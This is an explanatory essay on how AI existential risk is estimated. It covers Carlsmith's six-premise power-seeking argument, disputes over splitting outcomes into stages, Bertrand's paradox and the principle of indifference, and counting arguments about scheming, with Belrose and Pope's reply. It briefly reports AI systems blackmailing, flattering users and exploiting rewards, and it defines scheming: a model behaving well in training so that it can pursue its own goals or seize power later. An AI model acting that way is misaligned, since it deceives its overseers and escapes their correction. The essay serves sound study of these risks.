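In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith used this rule to estimate the risk. He invited comments on the report in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). The report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that can outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans to reach their goals and understand how having power would help them.

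| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
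| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and warned that it was unstable. In the discussion of the draft he gave a range from 0.1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%.

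The original 5% estimate gives critics some support, since someone who examined the case for catastrophe closely and sympathetically concluded that it probably wouldn't happen by 2070. But 5% is about 50,000 times the probability that the detective should have assigned to Mortimer's guilt when first naming him. The estimate is also low partly because of the deadline. If people can build such systems by 2070 and have strong incentives to do so, the remaining four premises put the risk at about 10%.

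Evidence on a single premise can point both ways, as it does for the third, which depends partly on what kinds of system people choose to build. An AI with only short-term goals would have little time to gather power and use it. Carlsmith also points out that a system skilled in one science, but not in hacking, persuasion or strategy, seems much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. But people will want to automate long projects such as running a factory, and they may prefer one general assistant to separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. He calls it an open empirical question how often training will produce a system with the wrong goals. So his 40% is a judgement about considerations like these, and he had no record of past cases to calculate it from.

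### Splitting an outcome into stages

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate meant being 95% sure that there would be no such disaster. Bensinger expected disaster unless something surprising happened. If disaster really was coming, he wrote, a careful study shouldn't end up about 94% confident that it wasn't. He granted that such confidence is right for some very conjunctive claims, just as you should expect not to draw a magenta ball from an urn containing balls of seventeen colours.

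He suspected that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for dividing an event into stages, giving each a moderate probability, and trusting their small product.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can give too low a result for several reasons. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and multiplying compounds their caution. Six stages at 95% each give 74%, but six at 80% give only 26%. People may also forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose two stages each have a probability of 50%, but the second is 90% likely once the first has occurred. The probability of both is 45%, but multiplying the two separate figures gives 25%. Finally, the outcome might happen even if one of the stages doesn't.

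The author also chooses how many stages the argument has. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's six premises don't include it as a separate premise. Someone who gives every stage a probability of 80% out of modesty would cut the estimated risk by a fifth just by adding that one.

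Carlsmith took the problem seriously and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. But he pointed out that refusing to split a claim can hide how much it requires. He also argued that the missing routes were mainly ones where the second or third premise fails, because his last three premises would be true in nearly any catastrophe of this kind. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or accidentally deploy one that had never looked attractive. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk, and even half would only raise his estimate from 5% to 10%.

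Gregory Lewis defended the method of asking how likely each further step is, drawing on his experience of forecasting. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic happening, and that this method usually lowers their estimates. He had used it on geopolitical questions, though with four steps at most. His experience is a good reason to use the method for AI too, but geopolitical forecasters soon find out whether they were right, while there are no past AI takeovers to check the method against.

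Others think Carlsmith broke the wrong outcome into steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports Soares's concern that it may be more natural to think of the catastrophe as something that could happen in any of several ways. The reviewer adds that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. His framing may lead people to underestimate the risk.

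The estimated risk can depend heavily on which outcome is broken into steps. Suppose that lasting safety requires someone to find a method that works, every capable developer to use it, the method to keep working as systems improve, and three similar conditions to hold. At 80% each, the chance of safety is 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of failure. Someone who instead gave 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe would put the risk at 26%, though the individual estimates would look just as modest.

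Separate routes to the same outcome add to its probability, a point to which Yudkowsky alluded with the first word of the title *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. If there are $n$ independent routes and each has probability $p$, the chance that at least one occurs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an outcome can come about by five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 41%. But Lewis warned that this kind of reasoning can also mislead people, because a list of fairly plausible routes makes the outcome feel highly likely. The routes also usually share conditions. If all five need a very capable AI, which has a 50% chance of existing, and each has an independent 10% chance once it does, the total is about 20%.

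We therefore can't use the conjunction rule to decide which outcome needs special justification. That depends mainly on whether people can recover from mistakes. If they usually can, catastrophe requires one safeguard after another to fail. But if a single serious mistake is enough to cause catastrophe, staying safe requires avoiding every such mistake.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Some critics think the case for catastrophe is too imprecise for anyone to test its steps. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the question because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

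They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment uses about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research. They think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also make predictions about current systems, and that a theory that makes none can't be falsified. They don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

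The book's online appendix does cite real behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect this behaviour if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognisably human and that most chatbots don't behave this way. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the good behaviour, because training repeatedly rewarded friendly talk and many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly.

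Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He could be planning to poison everyone, and one could even argue that most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. Nobody takes this seriously without specific evidence against him. The example is a good parody of arguing from the number of possible motives. But we trust the coworker because we know a great deal about people, and the dispute is about how far that knowledge applies to a machine that learned from human writing.

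Probability theory limits what both sides can say here. For any hypothesis $H$ and possible observation $E$,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. So if blackmail makes alien drives more probable, the absence of blackmail and similar behaviour would have had to make them less probable. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count bad behaviour as evidence for alien drives and treat good behaviour as no evidence against them. They can fairly call good behaviour weak evidence, because training might well produce friendly talk whether or not the system had friendly goals. Even millions of pleasant conversations add little if training would have made them all pleasant either way.

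Barnett and colleagues aren't quite consistent either. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also write that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If the theory predicts such plotting, observations can count against it. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares keep declaring new developments compatible with their views without having predicted them. For example, they say neither man foresaw that systems with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly.

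The essay drew several replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader argued that dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, so a sound argument can come before the evidence. When researchers produce such behaviour early, the reader added, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. Another reader thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's preferences were alien, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Someone else objected that this reply replaced Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one.

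Barnett and colleagues also say that training a neural network has much more predictable results than evolution, because natural selection can only act on genes, while gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection in the network. A reader replied that being able to adjust every connection doesn't mean the trainers know which adjustments to make. They supply only a simple measure of success and a rule for making adjustments, both short enough to fit in DNA.

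One commenter denied that Yudkowsky deserved credit for foreseeing how AI systems would misbehave. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Researchers knew that systems exploit badly designed rewards before Yudkowsky had written about friendly AI. Further examples are poor evidence for his larger theory, because people who reject the theory expect them too.

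### Believing a claim and taking precautions

Both sides have the burden of proof when the question is what to believe, though each tends to talk as if only the other does. A person needs strong enough evidence to justify either being almost sure of catastrophe or putting its probability below 1%. Bensinger made the point about low estimates when he wrote that "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism." Carlsmith agreed that the higher estimates were the conservative ones to focus on, but he thought a best guess was a separate matter, which people could distort by trying either to be cautious or to avoid sounding alarmist.

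The case for a precaution depends on what we give up for it, how large the possible loss is, and how much the precaution reduces the probability of that loss. The loss doesn't have to be likely, as with the flood that could drown the valley. By this standard, Salamon's remark about being safe rather than sorry was a reasonable start to an argument for care, but it wasn't an answer to Goertzel, who had asked why she was almost sure.

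A non-zero risk isn't enough to justify a precaution. In the 2010 essay, Goertzel imagines aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they come down and eat us. Nobody should plan around this possibility just because it can't be ruled out. The argument for precautions against AI needs some basis for its estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is small.

Precautions can also cause deaths. Goertzel expected AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend human life, so when a commenter compared reckless AGI research to the Holocaust, he replied that needless delay would kill his grandma. Whether a delay saves lives overall depends on the probabilities. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths, and future generations are left out, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered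 the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the delay would have to remove about 15% of that risk. If the risk is 0.1%, a year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the risk entirely. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

In his last contribution to the dialogue, Goertzel wrote that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but getting someone else's work banned takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This may well be true of democratic politics, but it doesn't show where the burden of proof ought to lie. Societies let people risk their own money and safety on a hunch, but ask for more justification when strangers bear the risk. For example, a company has to show that a new drug is reasonably safe before selling it, even if nobody has proved it harmful.

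Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities before deciding whether to go further. Barnett and colleagues similarly point out that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods for controlling AI have to work on the first AI that could kill everyone, but engineers can only test them on AIs that can't.

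Gradual progress would help with this, but it wouldn't be enough. As *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes, a less capable system has more reason to cooperate with people, because it would struggle to gain or keep power. Its good behaviour is therefore only limited evidence of what it would do once it could take power and keep it. Anyone who wants to proceed by trial and error needs some reason to think that the mistakes of weak systems will reveal the dangers of strong ones.

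## The view that ignorance about AI goals supports neither side

Yudkowsky thinks optimists are counting on a very narrow range of outcomes, and Goertzel made much the same complaint about pessimists. Each complaint assumes a neutral starting point that the other side has left without good reason. Some people doubt that such a starting point exists. They think someone who knows nothing about how an AI will get its goals can't say that most possible goals are bad for people, or that most are harmless, because "most" means nothing until somebody chooses a measure over the possible goals.

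Giving every possible goal the same weight requires a list of goals, and no ready-made list exists. "Make paperclips" could be one goal, or there could be a separate goal for every size of paperclip. Someone who splits it into a million sizes makes paperclip goals a million times more numerous without learning anything about AI. If goals vary continuously (a machine might care about paperclips and staples in any proportion), there are infinitely many of each kind, and counting them can't show what share each kind makes up.

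### Three answers about a random chord

The standard example of this problem is a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius $r$. If you choose a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

Each side of the triangle has length $\sqrt{3}\,r$ and lies at a distance of $r/2$ from the centre. A chord at distance $d$ from the centre has length

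$$2\sqrt{r^2 - d^2}$$

which is greater than $\sqrt{3}\,r$ exactly when $d$ is less than $r/2$. So we only need the probability that the chord passes within half a radius of the centre.

Suppose we pick two points on the circumference at random and join them with a chord. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits on one of the points. The three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the other point falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

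Suppose instead that we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. Half of the points on the radius are less than $r/2$ from the centre, so the probability is 1/2.

We could also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as a midpoint. The chord is long enough only if the point falls inside the circle of radius $r/2$ with the same center, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

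All three calculations are correct, and each applies the principle of indifference. Their answers differ because spreading probability evenly over distances from the centre spreads it unevenly over areas or arcs. A fourth method, choosing the chord's length evenly between zero and the diameter, gives about 13%.

The answer depends on how someone draws the chord, which "random" doesn't specify. Dice, like the lottery machine, rarely cause this problem. We make them so that each face is equally likely, as the philosopher of science John Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*.

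### One AI and three starting probabilities

The same thing can happen with an AI. Suppose an AI is safe (its goals are human-compatible) if it cares about people or defers to them, where deferring means letting them correct it and switch it off. Three people who know nothing else about the AI each apply the principle of indifference, treating caring and deferring as independent.

| What gets equal weight | Calculation | Probability that the AI is safe |
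|---|---|---|
| Ten goals, one of them humane | 1/10 | 10% |
| The same ten goals, plus an even chance of deference | 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) | 55% |
| Caring or not caring, and deferring or not deferring | 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) | 75% |

These people have the same evidence and differ only in how they divide the possibilities. The person at 10% would accuse anyone who expects safety of privileging a hypothesis, and the person at 75% would accuse anyone who expects danger of the same thing.

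Dividing the goals more finely doesn't help the pessimist much. If only one goal in a thousand is humane, counting goals alone gives 0.1%, but adding an even chance of deference still brings the total to just over 50%. Nearly all of that comes from the assumption about deference, which rests on the thought that the AI will either defer or not. That is no better than the Australian's reasoning about his lottery ticket. A pessimist could reply that deference is only one of ten attitudes an AI might have towards people, which would make the total 19%, but "one of ten" is also a choice about how to divide the possibilities.

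### Rules for dividing the possibilities

Philosophers and physicists have looked for a rule that picks out the right division. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question has one correct answer. The question leaves the circle's size and position unspecified, so the answer shouldn't change if someone moves or enlarges the circle. Only the method that picks a point along a radius meets this requirement, so Jaynes answered 1/2. He also tossed straws onto a circle on the floor, and the chords they made fitted his answer.

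The straws matched Jaynes's prediction because the person throwing them wasn't aiming at any particular part of the circle. Someone who draws chords by marking two random points on the rim will still get 1/3. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Nicholas Shackel argues that Jaynes's appeal to symmetry doesn't resolve the paradox, and that the paradox still refutes the general principle. Even if Jaynes was right about chords, to use his method on AI we would need to know which changes to the description of an AI, like moving the circle, should leave the probability of a humane goal the same. Nobody has said which changes those are.

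The philosopher Roger White defended indifference differently in 2010. Suppose you know only that a square's sides are no longer than two feet. You might think your evidence favours neither a side under one foot nor a side over one foot. You might also think it favours none of these four ranges of area over the others: zero to one square foot, one to two, two to three, or three to four. But a side under one foot is the same as an area under one square foot, so the smallest range would have as much support as each of the others and as much as the other three combined, which is impossible.

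White points out that this contradiction arises before anyone has assigned a probability, so at least one judgement that the evidence was balanced must be wrong. He can keep the principle of indifference, since it applies only where the evidence is balanced. I think that's a fair defence, but it makes the principle much harder to use in arguments about AI. Someone who wants to count goals would first have to show that the evidence is balanced between a humane goal and each of the others.

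Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) offers a partial solution. Huemer thinks that when one set of possibilities explains another, we should spread our probability evenly over the explanatory set. Suppose a train took between one and two hours to travel 100 miles, so its average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour. An even spread over times gives a 1/2 chance that the journey took less than 90 minutes, whereas an even spread over speeds gives 2/3. The train's speed explains how long the journey took, so Huemer's rule favours 2/3.

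The rule matters for learning from experience. In *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, a plain-language version of the paper, Huemer imagines that you've observed some honey badgers and all of them were mean. If you started by giving equal probability to every possible sequence of mean and gentle badgers, then even after ten mean ones the chance that the next is mean would still be 1/2. If you instead started with an even spread over how strongly badgers tend to be mean, which explains the sequence, the chance after $n$ mean badgers would be

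$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

or 11/12 after ten. Giving equal weight to every fully detailed possibility sounds modest, but here it would stop you from learning anything.

Under Huemer's rule, we should start from what produces an AI's goals rather than from the goals themselves. The training data, the training method and the behaviour that developers reward all help to explain which goals an AI ends up with. We should therefore be suspicious of spreading probability evenly over possible goals, and also of giving doom and survival equal odds. The rule doesn't supply replacement probabilities, since nobody has a neutral list of training processes. But we know something about the processes that developers use, and we should use that knowledge before falling back on indifference.

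### Description length depends on the language

One could try to avoid all this by giving more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. The calculation that put human values 100 bits behind paperclips did this, but the length of a description depends on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages $A$ and $B$,

$$|L_A(G) - L_B(G)| \le c$$

where $L_A(G)$ and $L_B(G)$ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the goal system $G$ in each language. The constant $c$ is the length of a program that translates between them (the longer one, if the two directions differ). It depends on the languages but not on $G$.

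This result is reassuring for someone predicting a very long sequence of data, because $c$ eventually becomes small compared with everything else. A single goal system provides no such growing sequence, so $c$ can still matter. With a translator of only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, changing the language could remove the whole gap between human values and paperclips, and real translators can be far longer.

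A language could have a separate code for each of about a million concepts, all of the same length. Each code would take about 20 bits, so the code for "kindness" would be no longer than the code for "paperclip". A pessimist can fairly object that most of the description of human values is hidden in the language's dictionary, where somebody had to put it.

However, a network that learns from an enormous amount of human writing may well acquire such a dictionary. Describing kindness to it from scratch might take a great many bits, while picking out an idea it already has might take few. Whether training ever gives a network goals in this second way depends on how training works, and we can't settle that by choosing a convenient language.

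### Counting the measures

In spring 2026, people on LessWrong argued about the choice of measure after one writer compared Bertrand's puzzle with the usual case for expecting AI to have bad goals. The writer was criticising counting arguments, which infer that something is likely because more of the possibilities have it. Describing an AI in terms of "goals" greatly simplifies a very complicated mind, and the writer thought this could distort proportions, much as a flat map can make Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

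The writer didn't dismiss every counting argument, and was equally sceptical of optimists who claimed to know what future AIs would want. The writer advised spending less time on proportions and more on the process that selects an AI's goals.

A commenter thought this only moved the problem up a level, because we may be unsure which measure to use, but almost none of them gives much weight to minds that value human happiness. The writer answered that this was also a counting argument, applied to measures instead of minds, and had the same weakness.

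The writer was right as a point of logic. We need a measure on measures to say "almost none of the measures." Shackel considers a similar proposal for Bertrand's puzzle, that we should be indifferent among ways of being indifferent, and argues that it fails too. Averaging the three standard answers gives 13/36, or about 36%. Including the method that chooses the chord's length lowers the average to about 30%, so the result depends on which methods someone happened to think of.

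The commenter also gave examples that don't depend on counting measures. One was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. If a random string of bits set its values, with shorter strings more likely, the commenter would bet at 999,999 to 1 that it wouldn't be devoted to making anime catgirls. A catgirl-making AIXI would be likely only if someone built catgirls into the weighting. The writer suspected that there's no single correct way to encode values, but admitted that some encodings look stranger than others, and agreed with the general point.

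Doubting that there is a neutral prior doesn't mean giving every claim an even chance. The writer did not think we should start at fifty-fifty on whether a superintelligence will spend its time making catgirls, and expected commercial pressure and the culture inside AI companies to select against such an AI. That seems to me a good reason to think it unlikely, and it comes from knowing something about who builds AI.

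The commenter's other example was closer to real systems: a neural network of the same general type as GPT-2, an early language model, but with a quadrillion layers. Among all possible settings of its parameters, some would presumably give a superintelligence, and a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The writer found this a more reasonable starting point, but answered with an example from biology.

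The writer claimed that hardly any of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and that most would produce a blob of brain or something similar. Yet mice, crows and people all have legs, because natural selection repeatedly favoured animals that could walk. We don't know how hard it would be to create a selection process that similarly favours AIs that don't kill us.

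In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI with a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible arrangements of a protein or a genome, claim that only a tiny fraction would work, and conclude that nature couldn't have found them at random. But natural selection keeps what works and builds on it, rather than searching at random.

The comparison with legs is a fair objection to arguments that only count possible minds, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to be kind. Legs help an animal find food and escape predators, so selection favours them directly, whereas concern for people becomes common among AIs only if training favours it or something that reliably produces it. Selection could also favour a dangerous trait, such as a drive to collect resources, even if that trait were rare among possible minds.

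By the end, the writer and the commenter disagreed less than they had seemed to. The commenter gave estimates, admittedly made up on the spot. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might have thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Pretraining on human text might raise that chance to about 20%, and later training might raise it to perhaps 50%. The commenter therefore agreed that almost all the work is in finding out what training does.

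The commenter still thought the initial count was evidence. They compared it to a growing mole, which is more worrying than a stable one, even though you should see a doctor before concluding it's cancer. The writer agreed that counting gives some evidence, unlike Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that it gives none.

Another reader complained that the writer's argument would rule out all probabilistic reasoning about new situations. I don't think it does, because evidence often makes the choice of prior unimportant. Suppose we learn something about Bertrand's chord that is 100 times more probable if the chord is longer than the triangle's side. The starting probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 become 97%, 98% and 99%, so people who disagreed about how to choose the chord now almost agree that it is longer. For AI, we would need equally strong evidence about goals, and we'd have to agree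 on how strongly it favoured one hypothesis over another.

### What a bet reveals

The commenter also argued that everyone assigns a probability to AI catastrophe, whether they admit it or not. The commenter's example is a bet about a separate reality whose fate doesn't affect us, except that we find out what happened. You win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone there, and you pay one cent if it does. Refusing the bet seems absurd, but accepting it implies something about how likely you think survival is.

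It implies very little. If $p$ is your probability of survival, and you care only about the expected amount of money, the bet is worth taking whenever

$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 > (1-p) \times 0.01$$

or whenever $p$ is more than about one in 100 billion. To find a particular probability we'd need a price at which you were willing to take either side, and you might not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists the chance that a radium atom decays within a year, roughly 0.0004, among its examples of probability claims. Physicists can check that figure against a great many atoms. We can't do the same for superintelligence, which is one reason *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* rejects published estimates as a guide for governments.

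Imprecise probability represents this sort of uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Someone who can't choose among the three answers about the toy AI might use a range from 10% to 75%. If a ticket paid $1 when the AI was safe, that person would buy it for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than 75 cents, but might refuse to trade at prices in between. The LessWrong writer described being similarly reluctant to bet near even odds and more willing to bet further from them.

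Such a person can still pass up free money. If they are offered the same ticket for 40 cents, and then another for 40 cents that pays $1 if the AI is *not* safe, they might refuse both, although the pair would cost 80 cents and return a dollar whatever happened. Someone who remembers the first offer can avoid this by considering the two together, but must then give up the simple rule of judging each bet separately.

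White raised a different problem with imprecise probabilities, which we can adapt to our example. Suppose a friend who knows whether the AI is safe takes a fair coin and writes "safe" on one side and "unsafe" on the other, putting the true answer on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin and it lands with "safe" facing up. The coin must have landed heads if the AI is safe, and tails if it isn't. Your probability of heads was exactly 50% before the toss, but if your range for safety stays at 10% to 75%, your range for heads must now be 10% to 75% too.

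White thinks it's absurd to become so unsure about a fair coin just by seeing which word it landed on. Defenders can reply that you've learned heads is tied to a question you can't answer precisely. The reply seems reasonable, though the consequence is odd to accept.

The size of the range matters more for AI. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times more probable if the AI is unsafe. A range of 10% to 75% for the probability that the AI is safe then falls to about 1% to 23%, so we have learned something. But if we had started with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, the range would not change, and no evidence short of proof could narrow it.

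Some philosophers therefore deny that probabilities can represent complete ignorance. If we know nothing, they say, we have no more reason to believe "A or B" than to believe A, even when A and B can't both be true. But the probabilities of A and B must then add up to the probability of "A or B", so all three could have the same probability only if it were zero. This view would explain why indifference produces contradictions, but it leaves us without any way to weigh a risk. People still have to decide whether to build the machine, and a rule of planning for the worst probability in the range favours caution as surely as choosing 10% would.

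### Claims that hold under many measures

We can show that a claim holds under many measures without counting them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the example of roulette. Croupiers spin the wheel at varying speeds, and we don't know how those speeds are spread. But a tiny change in speed moves the ball from a red pocket to a black one, so nearly any smooth spread of speeds gives red and black almost the same chance. The exceptions are spreads that favour just the speeds that lead to red, which we can ignore because no croupier can control the wheel that precisely.

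The commenter's argument works in the same way if we restrict it to processes unconnected to human values. Any match with those values would then be a coincidence. Someone could make a match probable by building human values into the measure, but that would describe a different sort of process. Neither Bertrand's paradox nor the objection that the argument counts measures applies to this version. It's a good reason to think that a machine with randomly chosen goals wouldn't share ours.

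Developers aren't choosing goals at random, however. In roulette we could ignore the precisely tuned exceptions, but here the builders are trying to produce one. Let $q$ be the probability that training connects an AI's goals to human values in a useful way, $s$ the chance of a value match if it does, and $\varepsilon$ the chance if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{value match}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,\varepsilon$$

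Suppose $q$ is 30%, $s$ is 50%, and $\varepsilon$ is one in 10^30. The probability of a value match is then 15%. Making $\varepsilon$ a billion times smaller or larger makes no noticeable difference to this probability, but halving $s$ halves it. This is why the commenter could start with thousands of zeros and still end up near 50%.

The argument is even weaker for human-compatible goals, which need not copy human values in any detail. Reasonable measures may give these goals very different weights. A pessimist would need to show that they are rare across the kinds of training developers might plausibly use, and an optimist who calls catastrophe the special assumption would need to show that they are common.

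## Whether training makes the intended goals likely

Developers train almost all current AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network is a long calculation with a huge number of adjustable parameters, which start at random values. The developers run the network on some examples, score its output, and work out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score. They then move every parameter a little in the better direction and repeat this many thousands of times. (If they use a fresh random batch of examples each time, it's called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.) The score depends only on what the network does with the training examples, so two networks that give the same answers on those examples get the same score, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

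This leaves room for a counting argument about trained systems. Many goals would lead an AI to do well on its training examples, but the developers intended only a few of them, so training will probably produce one of the others. This argument is better than the one about random minds because it counts only the goals that training doesn't rule out.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

The best-known version is about scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power for other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a model that pursues some goal and understands that it is in training. Almost any long-term goal could lead such a model to scheme. Whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples, the model has a reason to give the developers the answers they like, so that they don't change its goal and it can pursue that goal later.

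A model that doesn't scheme needs a much more specific goal than a schemer does to score equally well. Suppose the developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to perform. A model that scores highly without scheming must have as its goal gold coins in that episode, the reward itself, or a proxy for the coins. A proxy goal goes together with the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If every round gold object in training is a coin, the proxy goal "get round gold things" earns full reward.

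Carlsmith describes a "strict counting argument" that relies on these numbers alone. More of the possible high-scoring models are schemers, so other things being equal we should expect SGD to select one. He doesn't rely on this argument, because SGD might favour one class of model over the other. He compares it to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. Even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may prefer Mexican food.

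He gives most weight to the "hazy" argument. Models seem to have lots of ways to end up scheming and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can say why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but he still finds it persuasive. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model on varied, long, real-world tasks, and the model knows its own situation and is somewhat better than humans.

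Both versions assume that scheming would work, which Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt. Training might keep changing the model's goal even while the model schemes, so scheming would not protect that goal. The model's chance to take power might also never come, or come too late to matter to it. The more specific a goal has to be for scheming to serve it, the fewer goals would give a model reason to scheme.

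### Networks that learn to add

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by applying the same reasoning to a question with a known answer, which is whether trained networks overfit, or fit their training examples without learning the pattern behind them. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function (a rule that assigns an output to every input), whereas a network that overfits can do anything on them. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect SGD to produce networks that overfit.

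Before deep learning became popular, people commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated the danger with polynomials. Infinitely many curves pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting values between and beyond those points.

Belrose and Pope's numerical example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers, from a 2022 paper by Ethan Caballero and colleagues. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

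$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

Caballero's group used 992 addition problems for training. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 answers. A function picked at random from these would be right on only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems, and the chance that it would get more than half of them right is about one in 10^185,000,000. Networks trained on this task nevertheless learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

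The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more of the useless functions. In practice, wider networks usually do better than narrow ones if developers adjust the training settings to suit the width.

The useless functions can't be left out of the count as impossible, because networks can compute them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing well on the training examples and badly on a second set. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. In one comparison, they scored below 53% where guessing would score 50%, while a network trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%. Fairly small changes to the ordinary network's parameters would have produced the bad networks.

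Gyges finds a similar mistake in a 2024 paper by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that no machine could learn human-like intelligence from data. They estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, too many for any learning method to handle. But nearly all of those are nonsense that no speaker would produce. Gyges says the same reasoning would imply that a phone's autocorrect couldn't work.

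Belrose and Pope therefore conclude that counting arguments give no support to the fear of scheming. They object that these arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which they think fails because of the problem of choosing a measure. They think the hazy argument relies on it too, since "lots of ways" is a count of something nobody has defined. They estimate the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

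### What the failed prediction shows

The addition example refutes the strict argument as a general method. Anyone who says that most of the possibilities are bad, so training will find a bad one, has to explain why the same inference fails for addition. It's less clear that the example refutes the hazy argument, because Carlsmith never claimed that training must produce the more numerous kind of model.

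He answered in the comments that someone who knew nothing about how SGD behaves should have given overfitting a substantial probability, and that doing so would have been reasonable even though things turned out otherwise. He returned to Bob, who now lives in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. It is surprising to learn that Bob went golfing last week, but this is very weak evidence about whether he chose one of the city's thousand Chinese restaurants or one of its hundred Mexican ones.

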